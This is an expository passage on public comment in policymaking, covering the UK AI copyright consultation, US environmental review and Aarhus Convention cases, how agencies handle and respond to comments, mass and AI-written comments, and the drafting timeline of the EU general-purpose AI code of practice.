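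The British government seemed quite committed to a copyright exception for data mining that let rights holders opt out. In January 2025, while the consultation was still open, it published an AI action plan that recommended making British law on data mining at least as competitive as the EU's, which already had such an exception. Many musicians, writers and publishers concluded that ministers had sided with the technology industry.

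More than 11,500 responses arrived by the 25 February 2025 deadline, and the government published the results that December. Most respondents used the online survey, and their support for the four options was as follows.

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Strengthen copyright and require licences in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law unchanged | 7% |
| Allow training unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
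| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |

Because people chose whether to respond, and creative industry groups urged their members to do so, these figures do not measure public opinion. But the preferred option, which ministers had designed as a compromise, was unpopular even among the companies it was meant to help. OpenAI and Google both told the government they wanted a broader exception.

The government began to retreat from the opt-out long before it published the count of responses. By May 2025, newspapers were reporting that the opt-out was no longer the preferred option, and that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, regretted having named one. In March 2026 the government confirmed in a report on copyright and AI that it no longer had a preferred option, and said it would gather more evidence before changing the law.

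The government named its choice in advance, nearly everyone who responded rejected it, and the government dropped it. This counts against the claim that a public commitment makes comments useless. It is harder to tell how much the responses contributed, because the same people were also applying pressure in several other ways.

On the last day of the consultation, national and regional newspapers ran matching front pages against the plan, and more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios. In May, Paul McCartney, Elton John and hundreds of other artists signed an open letter to the prime minister. Meanwhile, the House of Lords repeatedly defeated the government over a data bill. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords, wanted the bill to make AI companies disclose which works they had used. The bill became law in June 2025 without that requirement,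 but the government had to accept a duty to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. It published the March 2026 report to meet that duty.

An earlier episode suggests that this sort of pressure could have been enough by itself. In June 2022, after a consultation, a previous government announced that it would let anyone mine copyrighted works for any purpose, with no opt-out. That was a firmer commitment to a more radical policy, but ministers had dropped it by early 2023, without another consultation, after the creative industries campaigned against it and a Lords committee criticised it.

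The responses in 2025 probably still helped. The deadline gave newspapers and musicians a date to organise around, and the published count made it hard for any minister to claim that the opt-out had wide support. Detailed submissions may also have persuaded officials that opting out would not work in practice, because an artist cannot easily attach a machine-readable refusal to every copy of a song. But ministers were backing away months before they released the count, while they were losing votes in the Lords. Political pressure therefore seems to explain most of the retreat, though the consultation helped focus that pressure.

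Most respondents wanted stronger copyright law, but the March 2026 report did not commit the government to it. The law stayed as it was for the time being, an option only 7% of respondents had chosen.

Retreating was easy for the government because no statute had changed and no company had built a business on the new exception. Stating a preference may even have helped the opposition, because artists who would have struggled to answer an open question about text and data mining could see exactly what the government planned and object to it.

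## Environmental review and the choice among alternatives

Environmental lawmakers have tried harder than most to make officials listen to the public before committing to a decision. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before building, funding or approving them. Agencies must also compare each project with alternatives, including doing nothing. They don't have to pick the least harmful option, so an agency can keep its planned route for a road even if a commenter proves that a better one exists.

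### Where an alternative can still get in

Many reviews begin with an environmental assessment, a fairly short study of whether the effects could be serious. If the agency concludes they won't be, it issues a finding of no significant impact and the review ends. Otherwise it prepares an environmental impact statement, a much longer study that compares the alternatives in detail.

*How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* (Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa, 2019) outlines the stages of environmental review as they stood in 2019. The agency announced that it would prepare an impact statement and asked the public what to study, a step called scoping. It then published a draft, typically took comments for 45 days, and published a final statement with its replies. After a further wait, typically 30 days, it announced its decision.

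Suppose an agency must approve a power line across a valley, and residents want the line to follow a motorway instead.

| Stage | What the agency has settled | What the residents can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The purpose of the line | A study of the motorway route |
| Comment on the draft | Which routes to study in detail | A small shift in a studied route, or conditions such as lower towers; the motorway route would need a new study |
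| Final statement | Its analysis and usually its preferred route | Corrections, or a condition such as no building work in the nesting season |
| Decision | The route | A lawsuit |

An agency could legally add an alternative after the draft, but under long-standing federal guidance, a substantially different one generally required a supplementary draft and another round of comment. Small requests were therefore much easier for officials to accept than large ones, as they are under the logical outgrowth test for rules.

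Scoping has limits too, because the agency defines the project's purpose. If the purpose is to carry power from a wind farm to a city, officials can dismiss a suggestion to put solar panels on the city's roofs.

Residents who miss scoping still have a reason to propose the motorway route when the draft appears, because they may otherwise be unable to object to its omission later. In a 2004 case about Mexican trucks, the Supreme Court held that critics could not challenge an agency for failing to consider alternatives they had not suggested in their comments.

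### What changed between draft and final

Ulibarri's team tested whether comments on drafts altered final statements. They found 47 water and energy projects in California with final statements from 2012 to 2017, and could obtain the draft, the comments and the final text for 27 of them. They trained a neural network to sort sentences into seven topics, including water, habitat and climate change. They expected that if officials had absorbed the comments, the final statements would devote a larger share of their text to the topics commenters had stressed.

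Commenters often emphasized different topics than the drafts did, but the final statements divided their space among topics almost exactly as the drafts had, and no topic's share changed by a statistically significant amount. The median statement gained 23 pages.

This method can miss the addition of a new alternative, the largest change a commenter can win. For example, a 400-page draft might compare two routes and spend 100 pages on water. If the agency accepts a commenter's third route and adds 200 pages about it, 50 of them on water, water still takes up a quarter of the text, so the software detects no change.

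Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness, because an agency could reverse its conclusion about an endangered species without using more words. They saw no substantial reversals in the statements they read by hand and did not think such reversals were common. They also excluded the formal replies to comments, which agencies usually put in an appendix.

Their result is also compatible with the public having had considerable influence earlier. People may have raised their concerns during scoping, or experienced officials may have anticipated them. The team could not check, because agencies publish little about scoping. They noticed that agencies often considered ten or more alternatives at that stage but studied only a few in the draft, such as the proposal, a slight modification of it and doing nothing. Even when a draft listed more, only one or two seemed realistic. This suggests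 that agencies make much of the choice before the draft, but it isn't evidence that the public has much say in it.

Other researchers have found that formal review has little influence. Ulibarri and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Adam Eckerd in which more than half of comments received only minimal acknowledgement in the final statement. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, analysed studies of environmental assessment and concluded that it played a limited part in decisions about project approval and design. They attributed this mainly to assessments being only passively connected to the decisions they were supposed to inform.

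### Comparing hundreds of cases

Larger comparisons show participation more favourably, but they include methods that give the public more power than a comment period does. *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (Beierle and Cayford, 2001) screened more than 1,800 published case studies and selected 239 about environmental decisions in the United States since 1970. Researchers scored each case on more than 100 attributes, usually as low, medium or high. Of the 195 cases with good enough evidence, 58% scored high for incorporating participants' values into the decision.

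About half of the 239 cases were negotiations, mediations and other small groups that sought agreement. The rest were mostly hearings, public meetings and advisory committees that did not need to agree. The groups that sought agreement did better on all five of the study's goals, which included resolving conflict and improving the quality of decisions.

Those benefits often did not extend beyond the participants. Of the 73 agreement-seeking cases that resolved a conflict, 36% did so at least partly because some parties were missing or the group avoided some issues. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, negotiated rules for cleaner petrol with business and environmental groups, but drivers who would have to pay for it protested angrily at a hearing in Milwaukee. Near Rochester, New York, an 11-member group agreed on a plan to control deer. Opponents delayed the plan in court, and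 someone left fake pipe bombs at the homes of two families that supported it.

Beierle and Cayford did not test timing. Agencies normally negotiate a rule before proposing it, so an early start may explain some of these negotiating groups' success. But their members also had longer discussions and more control over the result, and the study can't separate the effects of these advantages. Published case studies lean towards successes, although Beierle and Cayford found that this bias did not change their main conclusions.

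Newig, Jager and colleagues, based mainly at Leuphana University in Germany, took the same approach on a larger scale, comparing 305 environmental decisions in 22 Western democracies. They looked at how intensively participants and organisers communicated, how far participants could shape the decision, and how widely participants represented the groups affected. Participants' power over the decision most reliably predicted stronger environmental provisions in plans, agreements and permits, even after the researchers accounted for what the lead agency had originally wanted. More intensive communication predicted stronger conservation measures but not stronger protection of human health.

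A decision can be good for the environment without giving commenters what they asked for, so environmental benefit does not measure uptake. Participants' attitudes to the environment were another strong predictor, which suggests that power helps the environment most when held by people who care about it. Timing was not one of the three features compared.

In separate work, Newig and colleagues expected decisions to be better for the environment when people learned more during the process, but found no significant effect after controlling for the process and its context. This is slight evidence against the theory that early comments matter because they inform officials. If power matters more than information, holding a comment period earlier may achieve less than letting participants help choose the alternatives.

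### When an agency signs first

Before its review is complete, an agency may prefer one alternative but may not commit to it. The clearest American ruling on this distinction is the Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a case about whaling.

The Makah, a tribe in Washington state, stopped whaling in the 1920s, when commercial hunting had nearly wiped out the gray whale. After the whales recovered, the tribe asked the government to help it resume. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to seek a quota for the tribe from the International Whaling Commission. NOAA did not publish a draft environmental assessment until August 1997, after opponents complained. It signed a second agreement on 13 October and issued the final assessment on 17 October, finding no significant impact. The commission met the next day and approved a quota.

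The court ruled two to one against the government, holding that NOAA had made an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources" by signing the first agreement before studying the effects. NOAA could have made the agreement conditional on the review, but it didn't. The court ordered a new assessment. If anyone challenged that assessment, the government would have to show that officials had prepared it objectively.

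Judge Kleinfeld, who dissented, thought the majority had punished NOAA for having a policy. In his view, the government could still have changed its mind, because no whale hunt could start without further regulations. The majority also identified nothing wrong with the assessment itself. Kleinfeld warned that agencies would respond by moving their preferences into "the land of winks and nods". That would make it harder for courts to protect early participation, because judges can find a signed contract much more easily than an informal understanding.

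*Davis v. Mineta* (2002), a Tenth Circuit case, concerned a planned five-lane road through a park near Salt Lake City. A city hired a consultant to prepare the environmental assessment, and the consultant promised the conclusion before doing the study. The contract required the consultant to deliver the assessment by October 1999 and to have federal highway officials sign a finding of no significant impact by February 2000.

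In August 2000, federal officials asked for the finding to be removed from the documents before the public saw them, which suggested to the court that it had been written before the public could comment. The assessment seriously considered only two options, building the proposed road and building nothing. A law firm helping to answer the comments warned that this could lose a lawsuit. Federal officials agreed with many of the firm's criticisms but did not fix the problems. The Tenth Circuit sided with the residents. It gave the officials' judgment less deference because they had prejudged the issue, and it considered many of the costs of delay self-inflicted.

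These challengers could point to a contract, so they had an easier task than people who try to prove that an official writing a rule has a closed mind. Their wins did more to delay the projects and improve the studies than to change policy. Utah eventually built the road. NOAA's new assessment of Makah whaling considered four alternatives, including no quota, but the Ninth Circuit later ruled that the government also needed a full impact statement and had to apply a law protecting marine mammals. In June 2024, NOAA cleared the way for the tribe to hunt up to 25 whales over ten years. The first plan had assumed about four a year, so the long dispute may have helped to reduce the hunt, but the government still supported it.

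### While all options are open

The Aarhus Convention is a 1998 environmental treaty whose members include the EU and Britain but not the United States. It requires governments to let the public take part early in decisions on projects such as power stations and large landfills, "when all options are open". A government can breach this requirement by ruling out an option before it asks the public, even if it hasn't signed a contract.

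EEB's *Case Law of ACCC 2004–2025* (2026), a guide from a network of European environmental groups, collects the findings of the treaty's compliance committee, which reviews complaints. In one Dutch case, the government had agreed with the owners of the Borssele nuclear plant in 2006 that it could run until the end of 2033. The committee held that consulting people after ruling out options, including the option of not going ahead, did not meet the requirement. In a Bulgarian case, it rejected the argument that environmental officials should not question a project that a higher authority had declared of national importance.

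The committee accepts that governments make some decisions in stages and don't have to hold a full consultation on every permit. But a single consultation is enough only if it concerns a permit that covers all the project's significant environmental effects.

The committee has also ruled on short comment periods. UNECE (2007), the UN body that hosts the treaty, recorded a complaint from residents of the Lithuanian village of Kazokiskes about the approval of a nearby landfill. Lithuanian law gave people ten working days to study the documents and prepare to take part. The committee found this unreasonable for a major landfill, though it accepted that a small local project might need less time. It also held that the public cannot take part meaningfully once construction has begun.

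The Association for Environmental Justice's *Communication on non-compliance by Spain with the Aarhus Convention* concerned a housing development on traditional farmland in Murcia. People had 20 days over Christmas to examine the plans and comment. The convention's compliance committee found that too short, particularly because of the public holidays. It had accepted 45 days in a French case, which is the usual length for comments on an American draft environmental impact statement.

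In a case against Belarus, the committee also objected to a law that set only a maximum time for participation. A maximum protects the developer from delay but lets officials give the public almost no time to participate.

The committee found against Spain again over the Almaraz nuclear plant, which is less than 100 kilometres from Portugal. A ministerial order in July 2020 extended the lives of the plant's two reactors to 2027 and 2028. According to Landmark Chambers' *ACCC/C/2020/183 (Spain)*, the committee agreed with a Portuguese political party that people in both countries had not had a proper chance to take part beforehand.

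The Aarhus Convention has a better rule on timing than American law does, but its compliance committee cannot cancel a permit. The Kazokiskes landfill opened, and the Borssele nuclear plant kept running. American residents were better off in this respect because a federal court could stop a road from being built.

### The case against late comment and the case against long review

Some critics of environmental review think that comments on a draft mainly protect decisions already made. In their view, officials narrow the alternatives privately, then learn from the comments which gaps in the draft an opponent might sue over. The agency can fill those gaps with more analysis and leave the project unchanged, which would explain why impact statements get longer without changing their emphasis. In *Davis*, lawyers warned officials about such gaps, and the officials did not even add the analysis.

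Others object that long reviews delay useful projects, including wind farms and power lines, without improving them. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews, found that impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. Lawsuits can add several years, although agencies win most of them. The Makah hunt and the Utah road both support the objection, since years of extra review left the basic policy in place.

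A 45-day comment period takes up less than 3% of a review that lasts four and a half years. Agencies take longer than that to read the comments, do more studies and write replies, so abolishing comment on drafts would save more than 45 days, but most of the work comes before the draft. Abolishing comment could also remove influence that doesn't show up as a change between the draft and the final version, as when the invented aviation agency raised its minimum height for drones before publishing its draft.

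The objections to late comment are more naturally reasons to ask for comments earlier and to have agencies commit to less before they ask. Since 2023, the United States has kept an early request for comments but weakened most of the later protections.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Congress set deadlines of two years for an impact statement and one year for an assessment, along with page limits. It also required agencies to ask for comments on alternatives and effects when they announce an impact statement. The law has no equally clear general requirement to take public comments on a draft. That requirement came mainly from regulations the Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978.

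The council withdrew those regulations, the main rules on public comment, in February 2025 on President Trump's instructions. It used an interim final rule, so it made the decision before it took comments. The comment period lasted 30 days, the withdrawal took effect in April, and the council made it final in January 2026.

The Supreme Court then made reviews harder to challenge. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court had found that it did not adequately cover the extra drilling and refining the railway might cause. All eight justices who took part ruled for the railway. The majority held that judges should defer substantially to agencies on what to study, including which alternatives, and in how much depth.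 Under the decision, a flawed statement is not by itself a reason to cancel an approval unless the agency might have rejected the project after a better analysis.

This weakens commenters' position after the draft. An agency that ignores a suggested route now runs less risk of losing in court, and a resident who proves that the study was inadequate may still not stop the project. The withdrawal of the regulations could also weaken the law on commitments, because the judges in *Metcalf* relied heavily on the regulations' requirement for review "at the earliest possible time". Challengers can still cite the statute, which mentions irreversible commitments, but they have less legal support than the Makah's opponents had.

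Agencies replaced their own procedures in mid-2025, mostly with immediate effect. The Departments of the Interior, Energy and Agriculture now let officials decide in many cases whether to seek comments on a draft impact statement. A separate highway law still provides for comment on drafts, normally for no more than 60 days. It sets no minimum period, and the Aarhus committee criticised this kind of rule in Belarus.

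In principle, these changes keep public comment at the stage when it can most easily add an alternative. Someone who wants the power line to follow the motorway can still say so when the agency announces its study. But people who learn about the line only when a draft shows it crossing their land may now have no chance to comment. Those who comment early have no draft to react to, which is the same drawback critics see in the FCC's open-ended notices.

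There is little evidence yet about the effects, but the clearest early result is faster review. In April 2025 the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures that allow about 14 days for an environmental assessment of an energy or mining project and about 28 for an impact statement. The next month it approved a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. The Aarhus committee had found a similar period, ten working days, too short for the public to study plans for a landfill, and in Utah the 11 days had to cover the whole assessment. The mine had operated before, so a quick review was easier to defend than it would be for a new site.

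One fast approval doesn't show whether a longer review would have changed the project. Researchers may soon be able to compare agencies that still publish drafts with agencies that have stopped, but the projects may differ too, because officials will probably skip the draft more often for some kinds of project than for others. Ulibarri's team could compare drafts with final statements because agencies had to publish both. Outsiders can't do that where an agency no longer publishes a draft.

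## What officials do with comments after the deadline

An agency does most of its work on comments about a draft rule after the comment period closes. Its staff have to read submissions ranging from one sentence to hundreds of pages, decide on each provision, and defend each decision in writing. Even open-minded officials can do this badly if they have too little time.

### From inbox to final text

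At the EPA, the working group that develops a rule also handles the comments on it, as Gehrke and Paz explain in *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (2024). The group screens submissions for confidential business information and other material it should not publish, and decides which comments to post online and when. Staff or contractors then gather the form letters and split the longer comments into parts. They match each part to the section of the rule that would change if the agency agreed, so it reaches the person responsible for that section.

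Splitting comments takes a lot of work when a long rule attracts many of them, so agencies often hire contractors to help. Contractors may know the rule less well than the working group does, and they occasionally misread a comment or attach part of it to the wrong section, especially if the commenter did not label it clearly. If the pilot in the drone example buries the request to define "home" in a complaint about noise, the request may go to a noise engineer who doesn't work on the definitions.

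Staff then ask whether a comment raises anything they have not already considered. They respond most readily to new data and analysis. They disregard comments they find vague or off-topic, and may answer an unsupported objection by simply disagreeing. Checking evidence takes longer, particularly on a new subject. In comments on 40 US consultations about AI, Tran and colleagues found that 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which are papers circulated before peer review. Officials who want to rely on the cited research have to judge the quality of much of it themselves.

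EPA lawyers search the comments for signs that someone plans to sue, and they check that the reasoning in the draft replies will hold up in court. Senior officials and, for a significant rule, the White House must then clear the final text. The agency publishes its replies in the rule's preamble and often in a separate document. It usually answers comments in groups and identifies them by code, so people may have to hunt for the reply to their own argument. Gehrke and Paz say that the technical or legal details of many rules change at this stage, but the basic approach rarely does.

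### How a fixed date squeezes the work

Suppose the invented aviation agency must issue its drone rule 180 days after proposing it. It sets aside 75 days for the second White House review and 15 for its own lawyers and managers, leaving 90 days for the comment period and the staff work. Eight people can each spend six hours per working day on the comments, for a total of 48 staff hours a day. The average number of staff hours available for each comment is 48 times the number of working days left after the comment period, divided by the number of distinct comments once staff have grouped the form letters.

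| Comment period | Working days left | Staff hours | Distinct comments | Time per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 43 | 2,064 | 1,000 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| 60 days | 21 | 1,008 | 1,000 | 1 hour |
| 60 days, and the extra time attracts more comments | 21 | 1,008 | 1,500 | 40 minutes |

In those 40 minutes, someone has to read the comment, check its evidence, decide whether to change the rule and draft a reply. Staff will spend far less time on a two-line letter, but a technical study could take a week, and they have to make time for it.

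Officials who must finish by a fixed date have even more reason to prefer small changes to ones that need a new study, such as flight corridors. The most ambitious requests may therefore be less likely to succeed, even if staff read every comment. The people drafting the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI had even less time, with five weeks between the first draft and the second.

An agency can reduce the time pressure after the deadline by adding staff or by sorting comments as they arrive. The benefit of early sorting is limited because the organisations that write the longest comments tend to file them close to the deadline.

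### The duty to respond

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider comments and publish a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but it doesn't require them to reply to comments. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, traces how judges added that duty. In the 1970s, appeals courts began to treat a rule as irrational if the agency had left vital objections unanswered. In 2015 the Supreme Court went further and said in passing that the Act's procedures require an agency to "consider and respond to significant comments". The court did not explain where it found the duty, although its *Vermont Yankee* decision had barred judges from inventing procedures. Lower courts have followed the 2015 statement without hesitation, and Levin thinks nearly all administrative lawyers accept it.

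The term "significant" has no authoritative definition. According to Gehrke and Paz, the EPA mostly applies it to comments that are on topic and offer new data or a specific, reasoned argument. The agency may answer a thousand comments that only express dislike of a rule with a single sentence, but an engineer who sends measurements can expect a proper answer.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Ohio v. EPA* to suspend a plan to limit air pollution that drifts between states. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some of the states dropped out, and the majority thought the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned reply. The law firm Nossaman warned in a 2024 briefing, *Supreme Court Clarifies Requirement for Agencies to Respond to Public Comments*, that courts may find a rule unlawful because of such a failure.

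Levin sees several benefits in the duty to respond to comments. Judges can check whether an agency decided on relevant grounds, people who lose get an explanation, and officials have to think through alternatives they might otherwise have skipped. But Levin accepts that courts sometimes ask too much, and describes the scholar Jonathan Weinberg's doubts about how far the duty helps ordinary citizens. Weinberg thinks officials have their own agendas and care what ordinary citizens want mainly because they must write replies that courts will accept.

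### Replies without changes

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) compares agencies' citations of comments with changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Fan and Yao report that roughly two-thirds of the citations came with no change in response to the comment. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. According to Tran and colleagues, Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

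That explanation fits Shapiro's finding that agencies answered legal objections at unusual length but seldom accepted them. It also suggests that the SEC may cite companies' letters so often partly because companies can afford to sue.

Some of the people an agency cites presumably wanted the draft left alone, so unchanged text does not always mean that a commenter lost. A third of the citations did come with changes, a substantial share given that agencies had spent years preparing the drafts. Love's figure covers only citations, so it cannot show what happened to comments that no agency cited.

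Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) report similar numbers from a larger collection in *DOCKET*, which covers 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. They used language models to link comments to agencies' replies and to particular provisions. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. For most of the rest, they acknowledged the comment or left their position unclear. The 36% that received full or partial agreement is close to the third of citations that came with changes in Love's study, although Spangher and colleagues' description of agencies as "broadly responsive" sounds like the opposite of Love's conclusion.

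They also looked for commenters' own words in the final rules. When a comment matched a provision the agency had modified, the new text used the comment's wording in 10.8% of cases and paraphrased it in another 11.8%. For comments that matched newly added provisions, the shares were 26% and 32%. These figures leave out every provision that stayed the same, so they don't measure how often comments in general succeed. The labels are also imperfect, since human reviewers confirmed only 80% of a sample of the apparent borrowings.

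In these cases, an agency's published reply to a comment was a good guide to whether it adopted the comment's wording. Agencies adopted the wording of 74% of the comments they said they agreed with, compared with 2.6% of those they disagreed with and 2.5% of those they merely acknowledged.

### Mass comment campaigns

In 2015 Gina McCarthy, then head of the EPA, told the Senate that the agency had received more than a million comments on its proposal about which waters federal law protects, and that 87.1% supported it. About 90% of the comments came from mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation asks its supporters to send identical or nearly identical letters. The final rule matched the majority's wishes, but the majority was asking for something the EPA had proposed and already wanted.

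*Lost in the Flood?*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, covers 1,049 campaigns on 22 significant EPA rules between 2012 and 2016. The EPA explicitly answered the vast majority, but the final rules bore little relation to what the campaigns asked for. Most campaign letters are a few sentences or paragraphs long and say only whether the sender is for or against the proposal, which gives staff little they can use. The letters also take little staff time, because the EPA posts one copy of each with a count of the people who sent it.

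More than a third of the campaigns concerned a single climate rule, the Clean Power Plan, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Balla and colleagues don't claim to have measured cause and effect, and they cite exceptions. In 2014, the Federal Communications Commission proposed letting internet providers sell faster access, then changed course after campaigns against it.

Fan and Yao's EPA data also suggest that officials do not simply count comments for and against. The agency revised 62% of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68% of those that at least one supported, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some obligations had both supporters and opponents, and the two sides may have commented on different kinds of obligations, so this is weak evidence about any single dispute.

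*Public Pressure* found that 100 organisations mobilised over 80% of comments. Public interest coalitions run most of these organisations' campaigns. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord finds little evidence that the campaigns make a coalition's lobbying more successful. Coalitions do better when they bring in more members of Congress, but legislators disproportionately side with business-led coalitions. A public campaign aimed at Congress may therefore be trying to persuade legislators who already side with business.

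Judge-Lord's other work attributes more influence to campaigns. *Conclusion* finds that the more people raised concerns about how a policy's costs and benefits would be shared, the more likely the agency was to address them. Large numbers of comments of any kind also made agencies more likely to add a discussion of environmental justice, perhaps because courts more often uphold policies that many people commented on. Judge-Lord's separate, early-stage study of climate policy concludes that public pressure to recognise scientific and justice claims systematically affects policymaking. Much of this influence is on what agencies discuss when they explain their policies. An agency can add a page about poor neighbourhoods to the preamble without changing any obligation, so these findings are compatible with Love's.

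Holm and Goodwin (2025), of the Center for Progressive Reform, studied 52,715 comments on five energy and environmental proposals from the Biden years. They found that individuals mostly took part through mass campaigns, while organised groups sent very long comments, apparently with later lawsuits in mind. The duty to respond encourages this difference, because a long comment full of specific objections gives its author grounds to sue, which a form letter seldom does.

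### Machine-written comments

People flooded agencies with automated comments before modern language models existed. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the net neutrality repeal were fake. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho health proposal and submitted them to a federal website. His comments made up more than half of those received, and people asked to tell them from human-written comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government and withdrew them.

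Newer models make the sorting harder because they can reword a form letter for every sender. If 10,000 supporters of the drone rule each submit a different version of the same argument and the agency's software fails to group them, staff would have 11,000 comments to read, including the original 1,000. In the 60-day scenario, they would have about five and a half minutes for each. The campaign could then take staff time away from useful comments even if it persuaded nobody.

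Spangher and colleagues tested how well five AI models, the newest of them GPT-5, imitate public commenters. They gave the models proposals from 558 dockets (the public files for individual rules) and asked how the rules should change. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched one that a real commenter had made about the same proposal, but 65% to 82% of their arguments' framing and style matched what people had used.

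Comments written by AI models tended to sound like the work of cautious lawyers. About 60% of GPT-5 mini's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's claims. Only 5% of its claims opposed proposals outright, compared with 30% of people's, and it hardly ever argued from experience. Telling models to write as a labour union, or as one of six other kinds of commenter, barely increased the share of their claims that matched people's claims. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from other comments raised its matching share from 18% to 25%. The result makes sense because a model given only the proposal has no information about what happens on a particular factory floor. Models released since then may do better.

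A small clinic could still use a model to write a comment it wouldn't otherwise have time to write. The clinic would need to supply its own records and experience, since officials already know most of what a model can work out from the proposal. If the comment contains good data, the agency has the same reason to answer it whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Software that reads the comments

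At least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. One of them, the office that runs Head Start, a preschool programme for low-income families, has used language models on comments about a proposed rule. Corcoran (2023) argued in *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* that such tools could help agencies cope with mass participation but might also undermine the purposes of public comment, including accurate rules and effective review by courts.

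The British government's tool, Consult, uses language models to find themes in consultation responses and assign each response to those themes. The government reported that in an early trial in 2025, Consult produced nearly the same results as officials on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. It also reported that later that year, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. These savings are large, but the figures don't measure whether ministers changed more of their plans.

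Spangher and colleagues worry that a model summarising 100,000 comments would drift towards procedural points and give the agency what "the median lawyer would have said". Their benchmark measures what models write from a proposal alone, so it does not test how they summarise comments the public has already written. The risk is still plausible enough that an agency should check whether its summaries keep the safety concerns of unions as well as the legal arguments of companies.

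A summary by theme also represents common arguments better than rare ones. If 400 people complain about drone noise and one pilot notices that the rule never defines "home", the pilot's point may matter most to the final text but get lost in a category called "distance from houses". Contractors make similar mistakes, so it is more useful to compare the summary with their work than with a perfect reader's.

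Suppose the aviation agency's staff have an hour for each of 1,000 comments and spend 20 minutes of it on sorting. If software does nearly all the sorting, the agency saves about 333 hours, or seven working days for the whole team. It could use that time to study flight corridors, which would give commenters a better chance of changing the rule, or it could publish the rule a week earlier, which would not. Staff are more likely to keep the time for study if a statute fixes the publication date than if their superiors want the rule out sooner.

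Even then, faster sorting would make little difference for most of the citations in Love's study. Officials had already found, read and written about those comments, and in two-thirds of cases they left the text as it was. Software is more useful to a commenter like the pilot, whose point officials might well accept if the right person read it.

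## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, draft by draft

The drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had to read three rounds of comments before a deadline legislators had already set. They published each draft and often explained what they had changed, so outsiders can trace individual provisions from the first draft to the final text. Among frontier AI rules, the code is the closest thing yet to a test of comment timing, but it is a single case with no comparison group.

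### What the code does and who wrote it

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, came into force on 1 August 2024. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

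The Act sets out these duties in a few sentences, and the code explains how a company can meet them. Signing is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies in another way. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

The Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties took effect on 2 August. If there was no code by August, the Commission's AI Office could set the rules itself, according to *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

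The AI Office organised the work but left the drafting to 13 independent experts, whom it appointed as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 participants joined, including companies, civil society groups, copyright owners and academics, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page.

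Anyone could read the drafts, but only participants and observers who had registered in response to a July 2024 call could send written comments. The AI Office also ran an open consultation that summer, before any draft existed, and received 427 submissions. The code therefore had something like an advance notice, followed by three rounds of comment on drafts.

### The calendar

| Version | Published | Comments due | Days to comment | Days from deadline to next version |
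|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 21 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 55 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | 102 |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | No comments taken | | |

Industry critics complained that they had "only 10 days" for the first draft, in the words of the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a blog post from a technology trade body. The Commission had promised participants two weeks. The period ran from a Thursday to noon on the Thursday two weeks later, so both figures are right if the critics were counting working days.

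Many participants had less time than either figure suggests. The working groups met during the week of 18 November, so anyone who waited to hear the chairs had about a week left to write. Each organisation could send only one response and had to agree on it internally first. The second comment period was nearly twice as long but included Christmas and New Year.

The AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) feedback form allowed 2,000 characters for each answer on copyright but only 500, or about 80 words, for each answer on systemic risk. Participants could make longer arguments in supporting documents, but the drafters had to open a separate file to find them.

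The drafters were short of time too. They received 354 submissions on the first draft and published the second three weeks later. To read every submission, a chair would have had to get through about 25 each working day while also rewriting the text. The chairs admitted in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) that some passages had stayed the same because "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". Unchanged text therefore did not necessarily mean that they had rejected a comment.

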